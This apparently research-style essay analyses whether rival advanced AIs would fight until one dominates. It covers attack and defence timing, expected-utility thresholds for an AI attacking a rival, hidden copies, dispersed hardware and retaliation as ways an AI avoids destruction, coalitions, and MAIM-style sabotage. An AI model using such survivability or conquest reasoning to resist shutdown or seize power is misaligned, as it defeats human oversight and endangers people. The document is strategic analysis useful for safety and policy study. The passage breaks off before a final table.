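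A list like this shows which parts of an attack a more capable AI could speed up. Finding flaws might take hours instead of days, but if a rival connects one of its backups to a network only once a month, even a very fast attacker may have to wait weeks to reach it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly says that cyber conflict moves at network speed at the tactical level but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. The few seconds it takes to run hostile code are therefore a poor estimate of how long the whole attack would take.

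According to the same work, attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, while defenders have to keep their systems reliable and deal with more bureaucracy. Bureaucracy would matter less to an AI that could change its own systems without asking anyone. An attacker may also need more than one success to destroy a rival AI. A thief can copy a file by getting into one machine that holds it, but an AI that wants to destroy a rival has to reach every copy from which the rival could recover, so the defender may need to keep only one copy safe.

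Defence can also begin before the follower exists. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving defenders a head start with automated tools that find and repair flaws. If human engineers did 15 of the 20 days' work in advance, the defence time would fall to 5 days. If they finished a lasting defence before the leader could attack, the follower would be protected however far behind it was. Estimating defence time only from what the follower can do after takeoff therefore overstates the leader's chances.

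Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think it fairly likely that defence takes longer than attack, and also that the lag is longer than the attack time. They base the first judgement on research into cybersecurity, where attackers seem to have the advantage when investment is low. That advantage may not last as AI makes both sides better at finding flaws.

### How investment shifts the balance

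The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked how it changes when both sides invest more. Their model of cyberattack concerns zero days, which are software flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose that a system has N flaws and that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the attacker puts in A units and the defender D, neither more than N, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero days:

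A × (N − D) / N

The attacker finds A flaws, and (N − D)/N is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. The table is for a system with ten flaws, where both sides put in equal effort. Its last column shows the chance that the attacker holds at least one zero day if each side finds exactly the number of flaws listed, at random.

| Flaws found by each side | Expected zero days | Chance of at least one |
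|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 5 | 2.5 | Over 99% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When both sides put little effort into searching, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more openings. Once the defender has found over half of the flaws, further searching by both sides closes more openings than it creates. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling. They also find it in a model of ground invasion, where small armies leave gaps in a front that larger armies can fill.

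The last column shows that the defender might still be vulnerable after finding most of the flaws. Even when each side has found nine of the ten, the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of knowing the one the defender missed. An attack that needs several flaws is easier to stop. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four zero days. In this example, an attack that needs four flaws becomes impossible once the defender has found seven, because only three remain. A follower that builds several independent layers of protection can therefore be safe well before it has found every flaw.

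A leader will usually be better than its rival at finding software flaws. If the follower's software has ten flaws, and the leader finds all of them while the follower finds only seven, the leader holds three zero days. If the follower later finds the other three, the leader holds none, however much better it is at searching. A large lead in capability can therefore lose its military value, but only if the follower has time to find and repair every flaw.

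*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the result to two features of cybersecurity. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, and a fixed system has a finite number of flaws. But an AI that keeps rewriting its own software can keep adding flaws. If each week's changes bring two new flaws and the defender needs a week to find them, about two are always open. A follower racing to catch up would face this problem more than one that stopped changing its code. The defender benefits if both sides find the same flaws, since a flaw it knows about is no longer a zero day, and AIs with similar training might well search in similar ways.

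Physical attacks can scale differently, so an AI with secure software could still lose its data centres to bombardment. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a model in which an attacker fires missiles at a ship and the defender fires interceptors at them. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets through hits the ship, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. More weapons on both sides favour the attacker unless the defender can fill the air so densely that nothing gets through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible with missiles but find it more plausible with swarms of drones.

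Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) questions the common view that cyberspace favours attackers. She argues that assessments must include an operation's value as well as its cost, and that the skill of the organisations involved matters a great deal. From her analysis of Stuxnet, she concludes that attackers have less of an advantage against physical infrastructure than against information networks. So wrecking a rival's power supply by hacking may be harder than corrupting its files, and an estimate that uses a single offence-defence balance for the whole contest would miss this difference.

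### AI in cyber attack and defence

Tests of current AI systems give some evidence about how quickly attack times might fall. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, where length is the time human experts need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend predicted.

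At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a four-month lag means that the leader can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower can. With a lag of three to eight months, as the comparison of open and closed models suggested, the ratio is between 1.6 and 3.3. That advantage is real but hardly overwhelming. The follower can offset part of it by using more computing power, because AISI found that performance on its larger tests would probably keep improving beyond the highest budget it tried.

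Those larger tests, called cyber ranges, are simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 and completed a second range that no model had solved before. This improvement came without a new model release, so estimates of attack times that are updated only when companies announce new models may be out of date.

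AISI notes that defenders have also reported significant advances in using recent models to find software flaws. Anthropic gave its partners early access to Mythos Preview, but such a head start helps only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable model. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the head start was disappearing faster than expected, because GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Mythos Preview within weeks. Finding a flaw may now take minutes, but installing the repair on every affected machine can take much longer.

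All of this evidence concerns systems that people built. AISI's ranges are small, undefended networks, and the model starts with access to them. They contain no AI that could notice the intruder, move its own copies elsewhere or strike back, although AISI plans to add active defences. The results support shorter estimates for some parts of an attack, such as finding flaws and moving through a network, but the time a model needs to finish a range is not a good estimate of the time one advanced AI would need to destroy another.

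### What makes an AI hard to destroy

Copies are an AI's most obvious protection. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each copy, and the outcomes are independent, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of 10 copies survives. With 100 copies this rises to 63 per cent, and with 500 to over 99 per cent.

Making copies independent is much harder than making more of them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the attacker knows a flaw it can use to destroy every copy at once, and that otherwise it must attack them one by one as before. With 100 copies, the overall chance that at least one survives is only 13 per cent, and adding copies can never raise it above 20 per cent. Running different software on different machines, or keeping backups that are never online, would help more than another thousand identical copies. Anyone who multiplies the number of copies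 by the chance of missing each one has probably assumed independence without checking it.

A surviving copy also needs computers to run on, so an AI that has lost all its large data centres may no longer be a power even if its code survives on a hidden disk. The leader may then control the world for the time being, but it has permanently disabled its rival only if no one could give the surviving copy enough machines to rebuild.

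Spreading the hardware over many sites makes it harder to destroy all at once, especially if the sites have separate power supplies. But each site also gives an intruder another way in. An intruder with a 5 per cent chance of getting into any one site has a 64 per cent chance of getting into at least one of 20. Dispersal therefore protects an AI best when access to one site doesn't give access to the others, which conflicts with running all the sites as one closely connected system.

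The threat of retaliation also protects an AI, since a rival may not attack if it expects to suffer for it. This works only if some of the AI's means of retaliation survive the first attack. If the AI has eight hidden systems that could wreck the attacker's data centres, and the attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one survives. Humans might also retaliate on an AI's behalf. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that destabilising AI developments could rupture the balance of power and make great-power conflict more likely. An attack on data centres in another country could start a war with that country even if the AI in them couldn't fight back.

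Dispersed hardware and retaliation also make the timing model a poorer fit. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein based it on cybersecurity, where it is easier to imagine one attack destroying an AI or one defence stopping all later attacks. They think a conflict between AIs and humanity would be more like a conventional war, which their model doesn't naturally describe. A conflict between two AIs across hundreds of data centres would also be more like a conventional war.

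### Defending against many kinds of attack

A rival that is safe from hacking may still be vulnerable to other kinds of attack. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, examines whether AIs that obey their human controllers could stop a hostile AI from taking over. It rates biological conflict as strongly favouring attackers and cyber conflict as moderately favouring them. In physical conflict the balance depends on the situation, and in the other kinds of conflict it considers, the balance is unclear. The paper calls these ratings speculative and concludes that the overall balance is uncertain.

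Their main argument is the "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in any one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the defence as a whole fails. This follows almost directly from its premises, but it exposes a common mistake in adding up defences. If the defence has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding in each of five domains, and the attacker needs to win in only one, the defence survives 33 per cent of the time. If the same five defences are successive layers, and the attacker must break through all of them, the attack succeeds only about 3 times in 10,000. The estimator therefore has to work out which protections are layers on the same route and which cover separate routes.

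The study concerns the defence of human society, so its ratings don't apply directly to a contest between AIs. A pathogen can't infect a computer, but it might kill the people who keep a rival's power plants running. If robots did that work, a biological attack would not disable the rival.

The law also restricts the defenders in the study more than the hostile AI. A private security company has few legal options outside its clients' systems, and police can act only after someone breaks a law in their territory, while a hostile AI can ignore the law, break into servers and steal money. The defenders have other advantages, such as public trust and help from the authorities, and governments could give them wider powers. In a race between two companies' AIs, the law might restrain the leader more, because the leader would have to commit a crime to break into its rival's computers, which the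 rival could legally repair. But this is true only if the leader's AI, or the people who control it, care about the law.

In a comment on the study, Seth Herd argued that such defences could work against AI of roughly human ability but not against a superintelligence that can invent new weapons and strategies. He thought they might provide months or years of extra safety. Even a few months could matter in the timing model, because a follower that survives that long may catch up. But a new kind of attack may defeat a defence that works today, so defence times should come with an estimate of how long the defence will last.

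### Objections to the timing model

The simple model treats outcomes as all or nothing. An attack that arrives one hour before the defence succeeds completely, and one that arrives an hour after it fails completely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that a later version could use a contest success function, which turns each side's resources into a probability of winning. If the leader spends C₁ units of computing power on the conflict and the follower C₂, one possibility for the leader's chance is:

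C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the conflict, or how strongly an advantage in force affects the result. A leader with twice the computing power wins with probability 0.67 if m = 1, 0.80 if m = 2 and 0.97 if m = 5.

They also suggest a formula that depends on the difference C₁ − C₂ instead of the ratio. The choice of formula matters when both sides grow. If the leader goes from 20 units to 110 and the follower from 10 to 100, the ratio formula with m = 2 cuts the leader's chance from 0.80 to 0.55. Under the difference formula, the chance stays the same because the leader is 10 units ahead both times. An estimator who has measured the lead as a ratio should not put that ratio into the difference formula.

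An all-or-nothing model also omits partial success. An attack that destroys 60 per cent of a rival's machines counts as a failure because the rival survives, but it could lengthen the lag by months and make the next attack easier. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss partial victory only for contests with several rivals, where the leader might disable some and leave the rest.

They also assume that the contest happens only once. They defend this as reasonable if the first encounter between two AIs decides the outcome, and otherwise as a first step towards models of longer contests. The defence is weak if the leader can try again after a failed attack, or if the follower's protection wears out. The 0.42 in the example is the leader's chance of winning one contest, so the remaining 0.58 is not the chance that the world stays multipolar for good.

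A more realistic model would include actions other than attack and defence, and might favour the leader even more. The leader could use its time to spy on the follower, buy up scarce chips or slow the follower's research. In the example with a 7-day lag, the leader's attack comes three days too late. If the leader spends two days on sabotage that delays the follower by a week, its attack is ready on day 32 and the follower's defence only on day 34, so the leader wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that, if success were probabilistic and capability grew at least linearly, the leader's chance of winning would stay constant or rise over time.

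They generally reply to such extensions that a more detailed model is unlikely to reverse their policy advice, such as improving every AI's defences to make a multipolar outcome more likely. That could be right even if the leader's true chance were 0.9 instead of 0.42, so the reply doesn't support their numerical estimates. Some realistic additions would also help the follower, including defences that people build in advance and the risk that the leader's preparations expose it. Whether the leader would choose to attack at all depends on what it stands to gain and lose, which we can't determine from the timing of the attack.

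## Whether attacking pays and whether the weaker AIs combine

An AI that could disable its rival might still choose not to, because the attack could fail and the leader might already be doing well enough by trading with the rival or pursuing its own goals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for this by adding expected utility to their timing model. For each action, the leader weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then picks the action with the highest total.

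Let V be the value to the leader of attacking and winning, F the value of attacking and failing, and N the value of not attacking, which keeps the peace. If p is the chance of victory, attacking is better when

p × V + (1 − p) × F > N

Solving for p gives the attack threshold:

p > (N − F) / (V − F)

Three invented cases show how much the threshold can vary.

| Case | Victory | Peace | Failure | Attack if the chance of victory exceeds |
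|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap failure | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.33 |
| Punished failure | 100 | 60 | −200 | 0.87 |
| Bounded goals | 70 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |

In the first case, a failed attack does the leader little harm, perhaps because the rival can neither strike back nor withhold anything the leader needs, so the leader attacks even when it will probably lose. In the second, failure brings ruinous retaliation, so only a very confident leader attacks. In the third, the leader's goals need limited resources, and owning the world is worth only slightly more to it than peace. If failure were no worse than peace, the threshold probability of victory would be zero, and any chance of winning would be enough to justify an attack.

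In the timing examples, the leader's chance of winning was 0.98 with a 60-day lag and 0.42 with a 7-day lag. The first is high enough to justify attacking in all three cases, but the second is high enough only when the penalty for failure is mild. It is a mistake to use the chance that the leader could win as the chance of conquest, because the leader might not attack. Anyone whose estimate stays the same when the penalty for failure goes from mild to ruinous has probably made this mistake.

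### What peace and failure are worth

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more to the leader than peace, and peace somewhat more than failure. They conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. The penalty might be retaliation, or sanctions if each AI produces something the others want.

Peace is worth less to a leader that expects its rival to overtake it and attack. If there is a 25 per cent chance that this happens and leaves the leader with nothing, the value of peace falls from 60 to 45. The rival also remains a threat after a failed attack, so the value of failure falls from 40 to 30. The threshold for attacking drops from 0.33 to 0.21 when failure loses the leader little, and from 0.67 to 0.38 when its goals are bounded. An AI with modest goals may therefore attack to prevent a later attack on itself. Lowering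 only the value of peace would give a threshold of 0.08 in the first case and greatly overstate the leader's willingness to attack.

The threshold also ignores the option of waiting, because it compares attacking now only with never attacking. If a failed attack does the leader little harm, attacking at even odds is worth 70, which beats peace at 60. But if the leader's chance of winning will rise to 0.8 next year, an attack then is worth 88, so it should wait. If its chance will instead fall to 0.2 because the rival is about to finish its defences, it should attack now, so the danger may be greatest when a lead is about to disappear.

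How much retaliation deters depends on whether the victim can still carry it out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) works out how large the prize must be before a nuclear first strike pays, counting peace as zero:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the first strike prevents retaliation, D is the damage to the attacker if it doesn't, and I is the harm the attacker suffers either way. With I = 10 and D = 100, the prize must exceed 120 for an attack to be worthwhile if π is 0.5, but only about 22 if π is 0.9. The paper argues that this form of deterrence fails in a race to advanced AI, because the winner would dominate in every domain and the loser could not strike back. This holds only if the leader attacks after achieving such dominance. Before then, hidden weapons or a human ally with a nuclear arsenal can still make a failed attack very damaging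 to the leader.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first developer of superintelligent AI to be able to neutralise its opponents with little effort or risk. If they are right, the probability p that an attack succeeds is close to 1, and the damage the leader would suffer from a failed attack hardly matters. The leader then attacks unless its own goals make peace worth at least as much as victory.

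### Costs and gains of conquest

Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* argues that strong people don't take everything from weak ones because conquest takes a lot of effort, and because the most valuable resource is often the other person, and enslaving them largely destroys their usefulness. In his simple model, one AI conquers another when it expects the captured resources to be worth more than what the same effort would have produced elsewhere. Four things complicate this comparison.

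Conquest ends the attacker's trade with its victim, which may be much of its total trade if a handful of large AIs hold most of the power. But digital minds copy easily, so the attacker can run copies of itself on the captured machines and adopt the victim's methods. The victim can reduce this gain by spoiling its resources, for example by designing its hardware to become useless on capture. The attacker also has to move effort from production to fighting, then back again.

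Suppose that the rival's machines would earn the leader 30 units a year, that the leader now gains 12 a year from trading with the rival, and that the war would use up 36. Conquest would then bring in an extra 18 a year, and the leader would recover its war losses in two years. If the rival can wreck half its machines first, the gain falls to 3 a year and recovery takes 12 years. If it can wreck two-thirds, the leader ends up 2 a year worse off. An AI that plans for centuries would hardly mind waiting 12 years, so one-off losses do little to deter it. A threat to wreck resources can deter a patient AI if carrying it out would turn the yearly gain into a loss, though the leader might still attack to make itself safer.

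Human conquerors usually have to govern the people they defeat, and a population that resists can cost more to govern than it brings in. Political scientists give this as one reason empires stop expanding. An AI could avoid this cost by deleting its rival and running copies of itself on the rival's machines, since it would not have to persuade the copies to cooperate.

Conquest is not always this easy. Hoffman noted that a conqueror may be unable to copy the algorithms of some minds, such as brain emulations, without also copying their goals. A captured system could contain hidden code that harms its new owner, and an AI whose power plants depend on human workers still has to deal with a human population. Owen Cotton-Barratt added in a comment that an AI might put some value on not seizing control, in which case its rivals' resources could serve it better if the rivals kept them.

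A weaker AI can even win if its rival is slow to switch resources to conflict. Suppose one AI has 100 units of computing power, of which only 5 are ready for conflict, and a rival has 40 units, of which 20 are ready. By the ratio formula with a decisiveness of 2, the smaller AI wins with probability 0.94. If the larger one has time to raise its forces to 40 units, the smaller one's chance falls to 0.20. Every AI might prefer that all of them only trade, yet the first to prepare for war gains a large advantage. Total resources can therefore be a poor guide to who could conquer whom, and the estimator should consider how much each AI could bring to a fight within the attack time.

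### Not knowing who is ahead

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next let both AIs choose among attacking, defending and pursuing other goals. The follower rarely gains by attacking, because the leader's attack would arrive first. An AI that doesn't know whether it leads or follows might be the follower, so they conclude that this uncertainty makes defence more attractive.

In the earlier example, an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 20, and the lag is 7 days. Suppose an AI expects its rival to attack. If it is ahead and attacks, it strikes on day 30, a week before the rival can, and wins. If it is behind and attacks, the rival destroys it first. If it defends, its defence is ready on day 20 if it is ahead and day 27 if it is behind, in time either way. Let victory be worth 100, survival behind a defence 55 and destruction 0. Attacking is then better only if the AI is more than 55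 per cent sure that it is ahead. Many AIs might be less sure than that, because rivals are only weeks apart and developers use their best models in private.

The result depends on defence being quick. If defence takes 35 days, an AI that is ahead still finishes in time, on day 35, before its rival's attack on day 37. An AI that is behind finishes on day 42, which is too late, and it loses whatever it does. Attacking now gives 100 if the AI is ahead and 0 if it is behind, while defending gives 55 or 0, so attacking is better whatever the odds of being ahead. If defence does take longer than attack, uncertainty about who leads won't restrain an AI that expects an attack.

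### More rivals

Having more rivals also favours defence. A leader with an independent 0.9 chance against each of five rivals has a 0.59 chance of disabling them all. When failure is punished, a 0.9 chance is just enough to justify attacking one rival, but the chance of disabling two is 0.81, which is below the threshold. If dividing its resources among the five also lowers the leader's chance against each to 0.8, its overall chance is just under a third, and it holds back even when a failed attack would lose it little. Each additional rival is also another possible attacker, which is a further reason to put resources into defence.

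An estimator rarely knows which case describes the leader, but might give a 40 per cent probability that a failed attack would do the leader little harm, 40 that the leader would be punished for it and 20 that the leader's goals are bounded. If the leader's chance of winning is 0.59 and it judges that chance correctly, it attacks only in the first case, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.4 × 0.59, or about 0.24. If it wrongly believes its chance is 0.9, it attacks in all three cases, and the chance of conquest rises to 0.59. An estimate therefore needs both the leader's true chance of winning and the chance it believes it has.

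These calculations assume that the leader fights all its rivals at once and that each rival fights alone. The leader might instead try to defeat them one at a time, using what it captures from each against the next. Whether this works depends on what the others do when it attacks the first.

### Balancing, free riding and bandwagoning

Political scientists say that states balance when they join forces against a power that threatens to dominate them. Suppose a leader has 40 units of computing power and five rivals have 12 each. The ratio formula with a decisiveness of 2 gives the leader these chances:

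| Rivals fighting together | Their combined units | Leader's chance of victory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 36 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.31 |

The number of allies needed to deter the leader depends on its threshold for attacking. Two are enough if the leader expects to be punished for a failed attack, three if its goals are bounded, and all five if it would lose little by failing.

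Each rival would prefer the others to do the fighting. Suppose that three of five rivals have joined a coalition against the leader, that each rival values survival at 60, and that a rival gives up 10 by joining. If the leader is going to attack anyway, a fourth member cuts the leader's chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.41. That is worth about 9 to the new member and about 43 to the five rivals together. The fourth rival stays out because it would gain less than it gives up, even though the group would gain far more. This is free riding, which students of alliances also call buck-passing.

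A rival has more reason to join when it knows its choice will decide whether the leader attacks. Suppose four rivals have joined and the leader would attack with a 41 per cent chance of winning, but a fifth member would lower that chance to 31 per cent and the leader would then hold back. By joining, the fifth rival removes a 41 per cent chance of being conquered. That is worth about 25 to it, more than the 10 it gives up by joining, so it joins. A few large AIs that can see one another's strength may therefore combine quite readily, but among thousands of small ones, hardly any could expect their own choice to decide whether the leader attacks.

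Bandwagoning, or joining the side of the would-be conqueror, helps the leader more than staying neutral does. If one of the five rivals stays neutral, the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.31 to 0.41. If that rival instead adds its 12 units to the leader's side, the chance rises to 0.54. A weak AI might join in return for a share of the spoils or a promise to be attacked last, though a leader that wins outright may have no reason to keep its promises.

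*Paths to singleton* lists joint suppression of a leader as one of the dynamics that favour a multipolar world. Some of the AIs taking part may want to keep the balance, while others may hope to become the singleton later. According to Hoffman, suppression requires the other AIs to detect the leader early enough to act.

### How balancing has worked among states

Many scholars of international relations hold that attempts at domination almost always provoke a coalition strong enough to stop them. They developed this theory mainly from modern European history, so European evidence can't show that it holds everywhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tests it in other times and places. The companion volume, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), contains eight case studies, including Assyria and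 its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas before and after European contact, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

Kaufman and colleagues tested the claims that states mostly respond to a threat of domination by balancing and that, as a result, systems usually contain two or more great powers of comparable strength. They checked the second claim more widely with a larger dataset covering most of the known history of state systems. They conclude that much of the conventional wisdom fails outside Europe. A review essay, described in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, found that evidence from this book and three others refutes the stronger versions of the theory. A weaker version survives, but only if it claims that states face pressure to balance without predicting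 that balance will result.

This seriously weakens the case for counting on coalitions to prevent a singleton. But the test is stricter than the question about AI requires, because it treats hegemony, where one state is much stronger than the rest, as a failure of balance. China was far stronger than Korea for most of the period from 1300 to 1900, but Korea kept its own king and army. A world of AIs in that position would still be multipolar as long as the leader couldn't take the others' power away at will. The cases also aren't a random sample, so the share that ended in domination is not a probability.

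*Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) compares China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815. Both had many independent states, frequent wars and shifting alliances. Qin conquered all the other Chinese states, but in Europe no state came to dominate the others and small states usually survived (Hui, 2010, *Rethinking the Dynamics of International Politics in Early Modern Europe*).

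Hui explains the difference as a contest between two sets of forces. Balancing and the rising costs of expansion protect the weaker states. A state that wants to dominate can overcome these protections by dividing its opponents, by deception and brutality, and by what she calls self-strengthening reforms. Reforms such as a national army, regular taxation and officials chosen for ability let a ruler draw much more resources from the same population. A reformed state also needs fewer allies, so it has fewer partners to reward or fear.

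Qin reorganised its army and administration in the fourth century BC. Its rivals formed alliances against it more than once, but Qin broke them up with bribes and separate deals, and it defeated its last rival in 221 BC. European rulers more often hired mercenaries and raised money quickly by borrowing from bankers and selling public offices, which did not build a state that could absorb its neighbours. On this account, the weakness of would-be conquerors and the coalitions against them both helped preserve Europe's balance of power.

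Balancing had also prevailed in China from the beginning of the state system, according to *The Dynamics of International Politics in Ancient China* (2010), another chapter of Hui's book. The system lasted 435 years before one state conquered the others. Hui's European period covers only 320 years, so Europe's record during that period can't show that a balance lasts indefinitely.

### From states to AIs

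Free riding should carry over to AIs, because it requires only that each agent cares about its own goals. The tactic of dividing opponents should carry over too. A leader could offer one rival cheap chips and another a non-aggression pact, then defeat them one at a time while the others stand aside. Self-improvement corresponds to Qin's reforms, and an AI might improve itself more thoroughly than any human government could reform its state.

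Other lessons from human states apply poorly to AIs. States lose strength as their armies march away from home, while an attack over a network takes nearly the same effort at any distance on Earth. Conquered populations may not hinder an AI's expansion either, so weaker AIs may lack two protections that human states had. Coalitions also need time to form. The states around Qin had generations to watch it grow, whereas a rival AI might have a few weeks and no clear view of how far ahead the leader is.

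If AIs can bind themselves to agreements more reliably than governments can, the weaker AIs may be able to form alliances in which nobody shirks or defects. Whether AIs can make such binding promises is a separate question, and the leader could also use them to make its side deals believable.

Historical cases rule out a probability close to one that a coalition will hold, but they don't yield a precise figure. A reasonable estimate might start at even odds, then rise if the AIs are few, similar in strength and easy to observe, and fall if attacks are fast or leads are secret. An estimator can check whether they have assumed that balancing is automatic by trying to reproduce Qin's conquest of the other Chinese states. If Qin can't win under any plausible inputs, that assumption is determining the result.

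### Deterrence by sabotage

A coalition usually forms against a power that is already strong. "Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes a way to stop a leader earlier, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed close to giving its owner a monopoly on superintelligence. The sabotage could range from covert interference to open cyberattacks to bombing data centres. Since each state knows that the others would do this, none would try to gain a monopoly.

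Sabotage avoids one weakness of coalitions, because a single willing state can be enough to stop the leader's project. If four rivals each have an independent 40 per cent chance of stopping it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 per cent. Each rival is still tempted to leave the sabotage to others, since the saboteur faces retaliation alone while all the rivals benefit.

The attack threshold also applies to sabotage. Suppose a state values a restored balance at 60, domination by the leader at 0, and a failed attack that starts a war at −50. If it thinks inaction would lead to domination with probability 0.7, inaction is worth 18, and sabotage is the better choice if its chance of success is above 62 per cent. If it thinks the probability is 0.2, inaction is worth 48 and the threshold rises to 89 per cent. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*,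 Burdette and Demelash similarly ask whether the prospect of advanced AI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival.

Critics doubt that states would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the MAIM proposal allows for. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose inspections and other ways to verify what a project is doing. Their reply defends MAIM against its alternatives, but a state that can't see when a project crosses the line will still act too early or too late.

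David Abecassis objected that AI could improve itself within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. As before, the outcome depends on whether the saboteur needs less time to prepare than the leader needs to finish. Preparing in advance would help the saboteur, as would setting an earlier threshold for acting, which leaves more room for error.

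Another criticism, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues, is that a state loses its programme whether it halts the project itself or suffers sabotage, so it may as well race. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 and stopping is worth 50. If sabotage also leaves the state with 50, racing can't make it worse off. If sabotage leaves it with 30, because it has wasted its investment, the state still races whenever it has more than a 29 per cent chance of escaping sabotage. Deterrence therefore needs sabotage that either almost always works or hurts the state much more than stopping would.

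Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway. They argue that it would then have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. The possibility that a state races anyway matters less for estimating whether a singleton will emerge than for keeping the peace. As long as rivals can keep wrecking the state's project, it gets no closer to dominance than if the state had abandoned it.

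Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and certainty about who attacked. The reply is that under MAIM a state acts pre-emptively by disrupting the dangerous project itself, so it needs no second strike and may not even need to be identified. This answers the objection about retaliation but makes MAIM more like preventive war. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that the threats never settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no side gains by changing only its own strategy, and that they encourage miscalculation.

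The threats may also fail to persuade. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises and made 285 explicit conditional threats. The opponent backed down on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent, and held firm or escalated after the rest. Without a comparison with similar moments when nobody made a threat, we can't tell how much the threats achieved. But the result is a reason not to assume that an AI will give way when another AI threatens a penalty.

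Some alternatives try to make an attack less attractive by making peace safer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use superior AI to dominate them. In the saboteur's example, reducing the feared chance of domination from 0.7 to 0.2 raised the threshold for attack from 62 to 89 per cent, so partial reassurance can work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours restraint, assurance and resilience over threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) concentrates on resilience, so that a country could withstand an adversary's advances without having to win the race or stop it. Reassurance lowers the risk of war, but if the leader's promises are false, it also gives the leader time to complete its advantage.

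Sabotage works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they are vulnerable now, because the data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and cyber defence could change this. States could then enforce the arrangement only with missiles, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

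The measures that protect a weak AI from conquest, such as hidden copies, dispersed machines and software without flaws, would also protect a leader from sabotage. The estimate therefore depends partly on who is likely to adopt them first. Conquest becomes harder if the weaker AIs do, but if the leader does, its rivals lose their best means of holding it back and are still exposed to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement, so any reduction in the chance of a singleton from MAIM applies only to those years.

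## Whether repeated contests leave one AI or several

A leader whose attack fails can attack again. In the timing example with a 7-day lag, the leader had a 42 per cent chance of disabling its rival. If it could try once a year at the same odds, the rival would have only a 7 per cent chance of remaining independent after five years. But the odds would probably change, because a side that comes out of one contest with more machines can use them in the next. Over a long series, whether winning makes the next win easier matters more than the result of the first contest.

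### The contest success function

The contest success function, which turned two AIs' forces into odds of winning, also works for more than two. *Economics of Conflict*, a survey, compares it to the production function that economists use to relate inputs to output. If n AIs have forces F₁ to Fₙ, the ratio form gives AI number i this share of the prize:

share of AI i = Fᵢ^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m + … + Fₙ^m)

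The exponent m is again the decisiveness of the conflict. Another survey, *The theory of contests*, opens with the simplest case, in which m is 1 and each side's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort. A higher m gives the strongest side a larger share of the prize, and a lower m gives it a smaller one. Here are the shares for three AIs with forces of 50, 30 and 20.

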